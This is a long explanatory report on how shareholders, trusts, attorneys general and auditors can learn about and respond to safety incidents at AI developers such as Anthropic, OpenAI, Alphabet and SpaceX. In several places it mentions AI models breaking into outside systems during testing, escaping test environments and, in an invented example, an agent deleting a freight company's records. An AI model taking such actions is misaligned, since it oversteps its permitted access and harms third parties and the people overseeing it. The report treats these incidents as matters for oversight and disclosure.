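|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 50.1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
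| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% | 10% | 31% | 52% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% | 13% | 38% | 64% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82% | 28% | 85% | Impossible |

Lower turnout raises the required support further. At SpaceX, a proposal that Musk opposes could receive every vote except his three times, and the company could still exclude it from the ballot the next year.

### Who controls the developers

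Founders usually keep control by holding a separate class of shares with extra votes. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, these shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary voting shares carry one. Alphabet also has a publicly traded class with no votes. Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder.

Musk's control is the most complete. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, and Musk's overall majority lets him choose the remaining directors too. SpaceX is a "controlled company", meaning one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its requirement that most directors be independent of management, and SpaceX told investors it intended to rely on exemptions of this kind. Bruce Herbert's investment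 firm could win 49% for a proposal at Tesla because Tesla has one vote per share. Herbert said SpaceX's terms close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door" at once, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

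- **Class A**, sold to the public, carries one vote per share.
- **Class F** is a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- **Class E** gives other employees a vote on a few limited matters.
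- **Class N**, held mainly by business partners, normally has no votes.

The founders vote among themselves on how to cast the Class F share's votes, and each founder who remains at the company has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, so outside investors have noticeably less than the remaining 49.9% of the votes. A public shareholder who wants a majority for a proposal on incident disclosure therefore needs to persuade most of the founders, which means at least four if all seven are still at the company.

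The Trust is a limited check on the founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a sound body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant in early October 2026, shortly before the offering.

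OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time. Its influence depends on whether it acts separately from the company it controls, and almost the same people sat on both boards when the structure took effect.

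### What the Trust and the Foundation can find out

Both bodies can learn much more than a public shareholder, though by different means. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, including a halt to a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive the safety information it gets. The committee can ask about an incident and hold up a release until it gets an answer.

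The Trust's rights are harder to establish because its governing agreement is not public, as loops noted. When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. Under the company's safety policy a year later, managers would share a decision to release a more dangerous model, and the assessment behind it, with the board and the Trust before the release. But Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and can do so again, so trustees cannot rely on it as they could on a right in the agreement.

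The Trust's directors have firmer rights to information. A director of a Delaware corporation can examine its records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, so a director elected by the Trust could ask for the logs of the test runs in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems. But directors owe the company confidentiality, and public documents don't make clear how much they may tell the trustees.

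Neither body has to tell the public what it learns. The trustees and Kolter's committee could each disclose every year how many serious incidents managers had reported to them and whether they were satisfied with the response. This would give investors information they now lack without revealing security details, and nothing prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from agreeing to it.

OpenAI's managers misread the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, so even strong rights would have helped little unless the committee had also spoken to the engineers.

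### Private engagement by large funds

Pension funds and asset managers often raise concerns in a meeting with the company rather than through a vote. Funds that track a stock market index have a particular reason to do this, since they cannot sell a company's shares just because they dislike how it is run. A fund might ask which board members hear about incidents, how quickly they hear, and whether the company has ever delayed a release.

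The public rarely sees these conversations, but investors sometimes publish their side. On 9 June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, wrote to Musk asking for a meeting and urging SpaceX to drop its ban on class actions, its shares with ten votes each and its limits on shareholder proposals. In their *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, the finance chiefs of New York City and New York State and the head of California's largest pension fund, also objected to the company's use of Texas law. SpaceX listed three days after the Council's letter and kept the ban. Investors have the most leverage over a company just before it sells them shares, but demand for SpaceX shares was so strong that even these investors could not use that leverage.

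The largest asset managers have become more cautious about what they ask of companies. In February 2025 SEC staff warned that an investor with more than 5% of a company could lose access to simpler ownership reporting if it pressed the company's management too hard, for example by implying that it would vote against directors who ignored its advice. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they considered the warning. Both now say they use these meetings mostly to listen.

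Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, limits what a listed company may tell investors privately. If a senior official intentionally gives material nonpublic information to investors or analysts who might trade on it, the company must publish that information at the same time. If the official discloses it unintentionally, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours. In 2022 AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million to settle the SEC's claim that its executives had privately given analysts sales figures.

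A company may share material nonpublic information with an investor who agrees to keep it confidential, but the investor then generally cannot trade the company's shares until the information becomes public. Most funds refuse such agreements because they trade every day. Private meetings therefore mostly provide details too small to be material and context for facts that are already public.

Such details could include many safety incidents. Between late July and 18 September 2026, a fund could have asked Alphabet whether its models had entered any outside systems. If the Gemini break-ins were as minor as Google thought, Regulation FD did not prevent Alphabet from answering truthfully. If Alphabet had refused, saying the information was material, it would have contradicted Google's reason for staying silent. A fund that asks specific questions can therefore learn something even from a refusal,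 but it has to know what to ask about.

Regulation FD does not cover conversations with customers, governments or journalists who are not investing. It also does not apply to private companies, so OpenAI can tell a large investor about an incident without telling employees who own shares, though the general ban on fraud still applies.

### Whether proposals achieve anything

A proposal requires little of its sponsor and obliges the company to answer publicly. If the board opposes a proposal, it normally explains why in the proxy statement, and the SEC's ban on false or misleading statements applies to that explanation. The company must also show the sponsor the explanation at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement. Even a proposal that wins only 5% of the vote can produce a useful statement. For example, if Alphabet wrote that it already informed shareholders of every significant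 incident, investors could compare that claim with what later came out.

There is some evidence that shareholder proposals lead companies to disclose more. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan (2021) found that large US companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders submitted environmental proposals, especially when institutional investors sponsored them. Those companies could already follow agreed standards on what to publish, but there are none for AI incidents, so a similar proposal to an AI developer might produce only general assurances.

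The main objection to shareholder proposals is that they let people with tiny stakes interfere in decisions they do not understand. This criticism would fairly apply to a request that a developer change how it isolates its test environments, because the right method may change within months and shareholders are badly placed to choose it. But a request that the developer count and date incidents leaves those decisions to engineers.

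The SEC also argues that proposals rarely win a majority and cost companies more than they once did, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). Sponsors withdraw many proposals, which the SEC takes as a sign that they use the rule to bargain. But sponsors often withdraw a proposal because the company has agreed to part of it, so frequent withdrawals suggest that proposals achieve more than the voting results show.

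Large asset managers do much to keep those results low. Vanguard's funds supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals they considered at US companies in 2024. Vanguard said the proposals were too prescriptive or did not address a financially material risk. Most safety incidents so far would probably not count as financially material either. Index fund investors can look up how their fund voted on an AI proposal in Form N-PX, the voting record funds must file with the SEC by the end of August each year.

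## Inspecting company records and suing on the company's behalf

Shareholders can force a developer to hand over its records through a contract or a court order, but not through a vote. Delaware law governs inspections at Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, and since 2025 it has let shareholders see much less. They can still get board papers, but usually not incident logs or full test results unless managers took those to the board.

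### What private investors learn by contract

Under the usual American terms, a large investor in a private company receives quarterly and annual accounts and a yearly budget, and may visit the company and question its managers. The largest investors may also appoint a director, or an observer who attends board meetings but cannot vote. The company can generally withhold trade secrets and refuse information to competitors. The terms do not mention safety incidents, so an investor who wants prompt notice of incidents has to negotiate for it. Most of these rights end when the company lists its shares.

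Strategic partners, which supply a developer with computing power or sell its models, can learn more through their commercial contracts. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board only from late 2023 to July 2024, but the two companies also ran a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, reported that such partnerships could give Microsoft, Amazon and Google sensitive technical and business information about OpenAI and Anthropic. A large shareholding does not guarantee similar access to information. Court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

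Some employees with shares sign away their legal rights to information. The vaping company Juul had staff waive their right to inspect its records when they took share options. When one of them demanded records anyway, a Delaware judge ruled against him in 2020 without deciding whether the waiver was valid.

People who invest through a pooled vehicle are even worse off. The vehicle buys the developer's shares and sells interests in itself, so its members own part of the vehicle but none of the shares. Under the Delaware Code, only a registered shareholder, or someone whose shares a broker or voting trust holds for them, can inspect a company's records, so the vehicle's manager may be able to inspect them but its members cannot. Before its listing, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in that stock, was void without the company's approval. Some buyers may therefore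 have paid for a stake that Anthropic did not recognise.

### Making an inspection demand in Delaware

Anyone who owns even one share in a Delaware corporation can demand to inspect its records under section 220 of the state's corporation law. The company need not be listed. Suppose an Alphabet shareholder had wanted to investigate the Gemini break-ins after the Wall Street Journal revealed them on Friday 18 September 2026. The shareholder would have had to take these steps:

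1. **State a proper purpose.** It must relate to the person's interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible mismanagement qualifies, but a wish to warn the public about AI probably would not.
2. **Describe the records.** They must relate specifically to the purpose. In *Moran v. Unation* (2025), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that a demand is precise enough if the company can understand why the shareholder is asking and what to look for, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*.
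3. **Send the demand under oath,** with proof of ownership such as a brokerage statement.
4. **Wait five business days.** If the demand arrived on Monday 21 September and Alphabet refused it, or had not replied by the end of 28 September, the shareholder could apply to the Court of Chancery.
5. **Show the court a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing.** This means some evidence, which can fall well short of proof.

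News reports can supply that evidence. *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence* (Rosenello and Brown) describes a March 2026 case in which a shareholder of the media company Paramount relied on press reports with anonymous sources. All five judges agreed that a court may consider such reports if the outlet is reputable. Prickett Jones (2026), the law firm that won the case, pointed out that shareholders usually have only public information when they draft a demand.

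The judges disagreed about whether shareholders can use reports published after the demand as evidence. Three allowed it, but only in exceptional circumstances. This matters for safety incidents because the facts often emerge gradually, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. A shareholder who sends a demand the day after the first story may be unable to use the more damaging stories that follow.

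A break-in alone may also not be enough evidence, since a well-run company can have an accident. The Alphabet shareholder would need some sign that directors or managers had acted improperly. Google's choice to stay silent for seven weeks might count, but a judge could regard it as an ordinary business decision. OpenAI's shareholders would have a stronger case, because the company itself published an account of the warning signs its staff had missed.

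Shareholders can seek company records even when the suspected wrongdoing did not harm them directly. The Court of Chancery ordered the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen to produce board-level documents about opioid investigations, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. People who became addicted to opioids suffered most of the harm, but the company faced enormous legal claims as a result.

A shareholder who wants records only to value their shares needs no evidence of wrongdoing. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2026) describes another Chancery ruling, *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project* (2025), in which the court decided which records such a shareholder may have. An OpenAI employee with shares could obtain the annual accounts this way, but they are unlikely to mention an incident that cost the company little.

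Shareholders generally cannot publish what they find. Courts once started from the position that inspected records were not confidential, as Delaware Lawyer (2020) explained. The law now lets the company impose reasonable restrictions on how the records are used and black out passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose. The public may therefore learn nothing unless the shareholder sues, and even then the company can ask the court to keep parts of the complaint sealed.

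### Which safety records a shareholder can reach

Before 2025, the Court of Chancery could order a company to produce whatever records the shareholder's purpose required, including emails in some cases. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing gave its shareholders more than 44,000 documents totaling over 630,000 pages.

Delaware's legislature ended this in March 2025. The law now lists nine kinds of record, and a court normally cannot order a company to produce anything else. The list includes the company's charter and bylaws, three years of annual accounts, minutes of board and committee meetings, and papers the board received in connection with its actions. It does not include most records that engineers create.

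| Record | Whether a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect it |
|---|---|
| Minutes of a board or committee discussion of an incident | Yes |
| An incident report the board used when it made a decision | Yes |
| An incident report the board received but did not act on | Unclear, because the law covers papers provided "in connection with actions taken" |
| Full test results, incident logs and engineers' messages | Only if the shareholder passes a much stricter test |
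| A report sent to California under SB 53 | The same, unless it also went to the board |

To get records outside the list, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. Richards, Layton & Finger (2025), a Delaware law firm, noted that this stricter test applies to emails and text messages. In *Moran*, the court took "compelling need" to mean that the records are pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and contain information the shareholder cannot get elsewhere.

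A shareholder might be able to get an incident log, since it could be the only record of what managers knew and when if the minutes mention only "a security update". But the shareholder would have to prove that the log was necessary before seeing it. A developer's own public incident report could help by showing which records exist. *Moran* is a weak guide to how courts would rule, because the company never appeared to argue its side, as A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) noted. The extra records the court granted included a fourth year of audited accounts, which are much less sensitive than a log of security failures.

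If a company kept no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest substitute, but no similar rule covers missing board papers. A shareholder therefore cannot demand an engineer's log just because nobody wrote a report for the board.

Managers now have a reason to keep awkward details out of board papers. Previously, shareholders could often get directors' informal records if the minutes contradicted other evidence. Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* described a case in which the new standards prevented this, but still advised companies to record important matters properly. Directors have reason to follow that advice, because gaps in the minutes can help shareholders sue them.

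### The directors' duty to watch for danger

Shareholders who find evidence of neglect can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company.

The duty behind most such suits over accidents comes from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it illegally paid doctors to refer patients to it. Its shareholders blamed the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. Under later cases, directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

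Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most company charters protect directors from paying damages for it. Allen thought few claims would be harder for shareholders to win, and judges dismissed most claims of this kind for more than twenty years.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. Managers had received positive listeria tests for years. When shareholders inspected the board's minutes, they found no committee responsible for food safety and no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that directors must make an effort to monitor a danger so central to the business. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety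 regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the directors were monitoring safety. The case settled for $60 million.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. After the crash, according to the complaint, directors treated it mainly as a public-relations problem and did not investigate whether the plane was safe. The judge let shareholders sue over the board's conduct both before and after the crash. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

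Shareholders of one frontier developer, Meta, have already been through the whole process. In 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, the Court of Chancery let shareholders inspect records about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and some of them later sued the directors for failing to protect users' privacy. The trial began in July 2025, about six years after the inspection, but the two sides settled for $190 million on its second day, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified.

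### When a developer's board did or did not receive reports

Safety is arguably as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell, since Anthropic sells little besides its models and promises in its charter to develop them responsibly. If so, a suit would depend mostly on what information reached the directors.

| What happened at the board | Likely strength of an oversight claim |
|---|---|
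| No committee or regular report covered safety incidents | Fairly strong, as at Blue Bell |
| Directors received reports, but managers left out the incident | Weak, unless directors knew the reports were unreliable |
| Directors read about repeated escapes from test environments and did nothing | Strong |
| Directors read the reports and approved repairs that failed | Weak, because a failed attempt is still an attempt |

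Anthropic and OpenAI would probably avoid the first kind of claim. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. A committee may not get the right information, but its existence makes it hard to argue that directors made no effort at all.

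The second row of the table describes a real danger at OpenAI. Former directors testified in 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had misled them (Fortune 2026). The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Microsoft had earlier tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. According to Hagey, Altman did not mention the test in a six-hour board meeting, and a director heard about it afterwards from an employee in the hallway. Directors have a good defence to an oversight claim if managers withheld information from them, so shareholders may find it hardest to sue the board in the cases where managers told it least.

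Shareholders can instead sue the managers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which covers their own area and includes reporting serious warning signs to their superiors. But the shareholder must again show bad faith, and a misunderstanding like the one OpenAI's managers had before the Hugging Face attack is not bad faith.

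A suit over software security has already failed for similar reasons. After SolarWinds was hacked, its shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because two board committees were nominally responsible for cybersecurity and the directors had not knowingly let the company break a law. The judge doubted that failing to monitor an ordinary business risk, even a serious one, could breach the oversight duty.

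California's SB 53 could make such claims easier to bring against AI developers. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Shareholders cannot sue under SB 53 itself, but if directors knew the company was violating it and did nothing, shareholders could argue that the directors had breached their duty under Delaware law.

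Inspected records can decide these cases for either side. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), a company had produced all the relevant records it would release, and the judge drew conclusions in the shareholder's favour from what the minutes left out, according to the law firm Duane Morris. In *Newman v. KKR Phorm* (2023), the records showed that the shareholder had no valid oversight claim, according to another firm, Morris James. Before handing over any records, a company can now insist that a judge may read all the inspected records alongside any later complaint. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) pointed out that this stops shareholders from quoting selectively and could help companies get oversight suits dismissed.

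### Who can bring a derivative suit

Most buyers of Anthropic's shares in the offering cannot bring a derivative suit over the break-ins of 2026. A shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong under the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders*, and the public could not buy any until November. The founders, employees and earlier investors such as Amazon and Google could qualify, but they have more to lose from a public fight with the company. New shareholders could still sue over misconduct that occurred after they bought, and courts have sometimes let them inspect older records that help to explain the later misconduct.

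Shareholders must also ask the board to bring the claim, or show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request fairly. And the company must have suffered a loss. If an incident took up only a few days of a developer's engineers' time, there would be almost nothing to recover, and no lawyer would take the case for a share of the proceeds.

Some settlements change how a company is run as well as paying it money. In 2025, after shareholders sued over its competition-law troubles, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on improving its legal compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. A similar settlement over AI safety could require managers to report every serious incident to directors, and shareholders could then ask to inspect the minutes.

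SpaceX's shareholders have fewer options under Texas law. To inspect records, a shareholder must have held shares for six months or own at least 5% of the company. Someone who bought a smaller stake on SpaceX's first day of trading, 12 June 2026, therefore has to wait until 12 December. Shareholders mostly can't inspect emails and text messages, and a listed company can refuse a demand that it reasonably believes is connected with a pending lawsuit.

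Texas also lets a listed company block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a threshold the company sets, up to 3% of its shares. If SpaceX uses the maximum, the shareholders who sue would need stock worth about $53 billion at the offer price. They would also have to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, or that the directors exceeded the company's legal powers. Delaware sets no minimum stake for an ordinary oversight claim.

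### Enforcing a public benefit

As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI must balance profit against other interests, so their shareholders can in principle challenge a decision that sacrifices safety for profit. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives directors wide protection. A decision satisfies the balancing duty if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. Directors who fail to balance the interests properly will rarely have to pay damages, because the law does not treat that failure alone as bad faith unless the company's charter says so.

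The requirement that directors be informed may be the most useful part of the law for shareholders concerned about safety. If a board approved a model's release without seeing reports of serious incidents in testing, shareholders could argue that its decision was uninformed. They would probably need the board's papers to make that argument, and would have to start with an inspection demand to get them.

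To sue to enforce the balancing duty, shareholders must own, alone or together, at least 2% of a private company's shares. At a listed company, they need the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. The shares are valued at their market price on the day of the suit, so at the second day's closing price of about $89, shareholders would have needed roughly 22,500. A few dozen private investors could reach that together, and a pension fund could do so easily.

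OpenAI's shareholders face a far higher barrier to suing while the company remains private. In October 2025, its staff sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, which made a 2% stake worth $10 billion. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, only a few holders such as Microsoft and SoftBank could meet the threshold alone.

People harmed by a model cannot bring such a suit, even though directors must consider their interests. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects or to the intended beneficiaries of its mission. Injured people have to rely on other law. For example, Fortune reported that several families have sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence.

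At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must also send its shareholders a statement that sets out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* noted that the law does not require an independent audit. The law does not require the company to publish the statement either, but because the company sends it to all shareholders, a new shareholder can ask to inspect the statements from the previous three years.

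Since the board picks the standards, it can easily choose flattering ones. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. According to Willison (2026), the mission in Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, was humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Almost any measure could fit either phrase. A board that wanted to inform shareholders could choose to measure the number of safety incidents and how long the company took to tell the people affected.

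Courts have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations. In a 2026 case described by CNA, a Delaware judge ruled that such a company need not accept the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. The ruling is little help in predicting how a judge would treat a board that released a dangerous model.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act against OpenAI without owning shares. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, is a charity. The foundation was incorporated in Delaware and works mainly in California, so both attorneys general have authority over it. They can demand documents and ask a court to stop the misuse of charitable assets.

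The attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions that included advance notice of major changes to its governance. CNA reported that the company's charter now requires directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This rule is much stronger than the ordinary balancing duty. Under it, a shareholder could hardly complain that a safety pause had cost money, but an attorney general could object if the board rushed out a model to please investors.

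In September 2025, Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California also wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT and requested information about its safety precautions. Investors probably won't see most of the answers, because investigators usually keep such material confidential unless they go to court.

No charity controls Anthropic, so Bonta and Jennings do not supervise it as they supervise the OpenAI Foundation, though Bonta can investigate it under SB 53 and consumer law. Anthropic has said that the company itself, and groups of shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough, can enforce the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which shareholders qualify.

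### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, not as a shareholder. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose for profit. He asked the court to undo the company's reorganisation, remove both men and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion in gains, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

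After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding on 18 May 2026, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

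Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that the jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit mission. The ruling does not show that OpenAI kept its promises, or that a donor with a timely claim would lose. It also should not prevent the attorneys general from bringing their own case, since they were not parties to Musk's.

Musk lost, but outsiders have learned more about OpenAI's board from his suit than from any shareholder inspection. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former director, testified before the trial that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Under Delaware's current rules, a shareholder would probably not have obtained that memo through an inspection demand unless it counted as a board paper. Musk's lawyers could question Sutskever under oath because their case had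 lasted long enough to reach that stage.

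## What the financial-statement audit reaches

A financial-statement auditor questions a listed company's managers every year without having to sue, whereas Musk's lawyers needed a lawsuit to question Sutskever under oath. SEC rules forbid the company's directors and officers from misleading the auditor. The auditor also reads board minutes, contracts and ledgers that shareholders could get only through a court, if at all. But auditors use this access to check the accounts, so a safety incident concerns them mainly if it might change a figure or a note in the financial statements.

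### What the auditor's opinion covers

The opinion covers the balance sheet, the statements of income, cash flow and shareholders' equity, and the notes that explain them. The auditor says whether these "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under US accounting rules. Irish auditors word much the same idea differently. Deloitte's Irish firm concluded that the accounts of OpenAI Ireland (2025) gave "a true and fair view of the assets, liabilities and financial position" of that subsidiary. Such an opinion does not address how a company's models behave.

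Auditors plan their work around a threshold, the size at which an error would matter to investors. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit or, at companies without steady profits, 0.5% to 1% of revenue. The choice of measure matters a great deal at Anthropic, which in the first half of 2026 had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). The threshold for that half-year would be about $35 million at 5% of the operating loss, $163 million at 1% of revenue, and $4 billion at 5% of the net loss. An auditor would be unlikely to use the net loss, because $72.4 billion of it came mostly from the rising value of the company's convertible notes. But even $35 million is probably far more than Anthropic spent cleaning up after its models' break-ins.

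SEC staff have warned since 1999 that even a small error can be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an unlawful transaction. This guidance applies only when the accounts contain an error.

The same problem of scale arises at OpenAI, whose audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported a loss of about $38.5 billion from audited documents, up from $5.09 billion the year before. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found it hard to know what to think of the leaked figures. An incident that cost $50 million would have added little more than 0.1% to the reported loss.

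### An invented break-in and the rule on possible losses

Suppose a listed developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, and its auditor sets the threshold at $50 million. During a test on 12 October, one of the developer's agents gets into a freight company's booking system and deletes records. The developer's engineers discover this on 20 October. The financial year ends on 31 December, and the developer publishes its accounts on 20 February.

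The freight company says it lost $300 million. The developer's lawyers think any payment would be between $80 million and $200 million, and they consider no figure in that range more likely than another.

The US accounting rule for possible losses, ASC 450, sorts them by likelihood. A company must record a loss as an expense if the loss is probable, meaning likely to occur, and managers can reasonably estimate the amount. A loss that is less than likely but more than remote is "reasonably possible". The company must describe such a loss in the notes to its financial statements and either estimate the amount or say that it cannot make an estimate. It can usually leave out a remote loss.

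| Position when the developer publishes its accounts | Recorded as an expense | Disclosed in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| The freight company has sued, and the developer will probably have to pay | $80 million | The claim, and a possible further loss of $120 million |
| It has sued, and a payment is reasonably possible | Nothing | The claim, and a possible loss of $80 million to $200 million |
| It has sued, but the chance of a payment is remote | Nothing | Usually nothing |
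| It has complained but not sued, and a payment is reasonably possible | Nothing | The possible claim and loss |
| It does not know who deleted the records, and managers think a claim unlikely | Nothing | Nothing |

When no figure in a range of possible losses is the best estimate, American companies record the lowest. Shareholders would therefore see an expense of $80 million, although the middle of the range is $140 million. International accounting standards, which companies listed in Hong Kong commonly use, require the midpoint instead. They also require a company to record a loss that is more likely than not, whereas the American standard, ASC 450, requires the loss to be "probable". ASC 450 gives no percentages, but accountants often read "probable" as a chance of about 70% to 80%. If the developer had a 60% chance of having to pay, it would record $140 million under the international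 rules and probably nothing under the American ones.

ASC 450 is weakest when the injured party does not know what happened. If nobody has shown awareness of a possible claim, the company need not disclose it unless managers think a claim is probable and see at least a reasonable possibility of losing. If the freight company blamed the deletion on its own staff, the developer's managers could honestly judge a claim unlikely, and their silence would help keep it unlikely. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about four weeks before it told the Australian agency. A company preparing its accounts during such a gap could leave out the breach because it judged a claim unlikely, even if the possible damages were large. Once managers decide to tell the victim, a claim becomes more likely and they must reconsider whether to disclose it.

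If no claim ever comes, the accounts contain only what the developer spent on the incident. Thirty engineers who each cost $1 million a year would cost about $1.2 million for two weeks of repairs. That sum would appear under research or staff costs, just as it would if they had spent the two weeks building a new feature. Accounts also do not record sales lost because a model was delayed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. A reader could not tell from that total whether some of the computers had stood idle during a safety pause.

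Copyright claims are much easier to find in accounts than most safety incidents. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. That dispute had known claimants and a fixed settlement amount, so ASC 450 clearly applied.

### How the auditor might find out

The invented developer's auditor has several chances to learn of the break-in. Auditors ask managers about lawsuits and claims, read the minutes of board meetings and look through legal bills. A large invoice from a law firm that specialises in hacking cases ought to prompt a question.

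The auditor also has the company write to its outside lawyers, who reply directly to the auditor. In the company's letter, managers list the claims people have made against it and any claims nobody has made yet but that managers consider probable. Under a policy the American Bar Association adopted in 1975, lawyers generally comment on an unmade claim only if the client has listed it, because saying more could expose confidential legal advice. If managers leave the freight company off the list, the lawyers will not mention it to the auditor, though they may privately urge the client to disclose it.

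At the end of the audit, the chief executive and the finance chief sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have told the auditor about known or suspected violations of law that could affect the accounts. If the engineers never told them about the break-in, they can sign an inaccurate letter in good faith.

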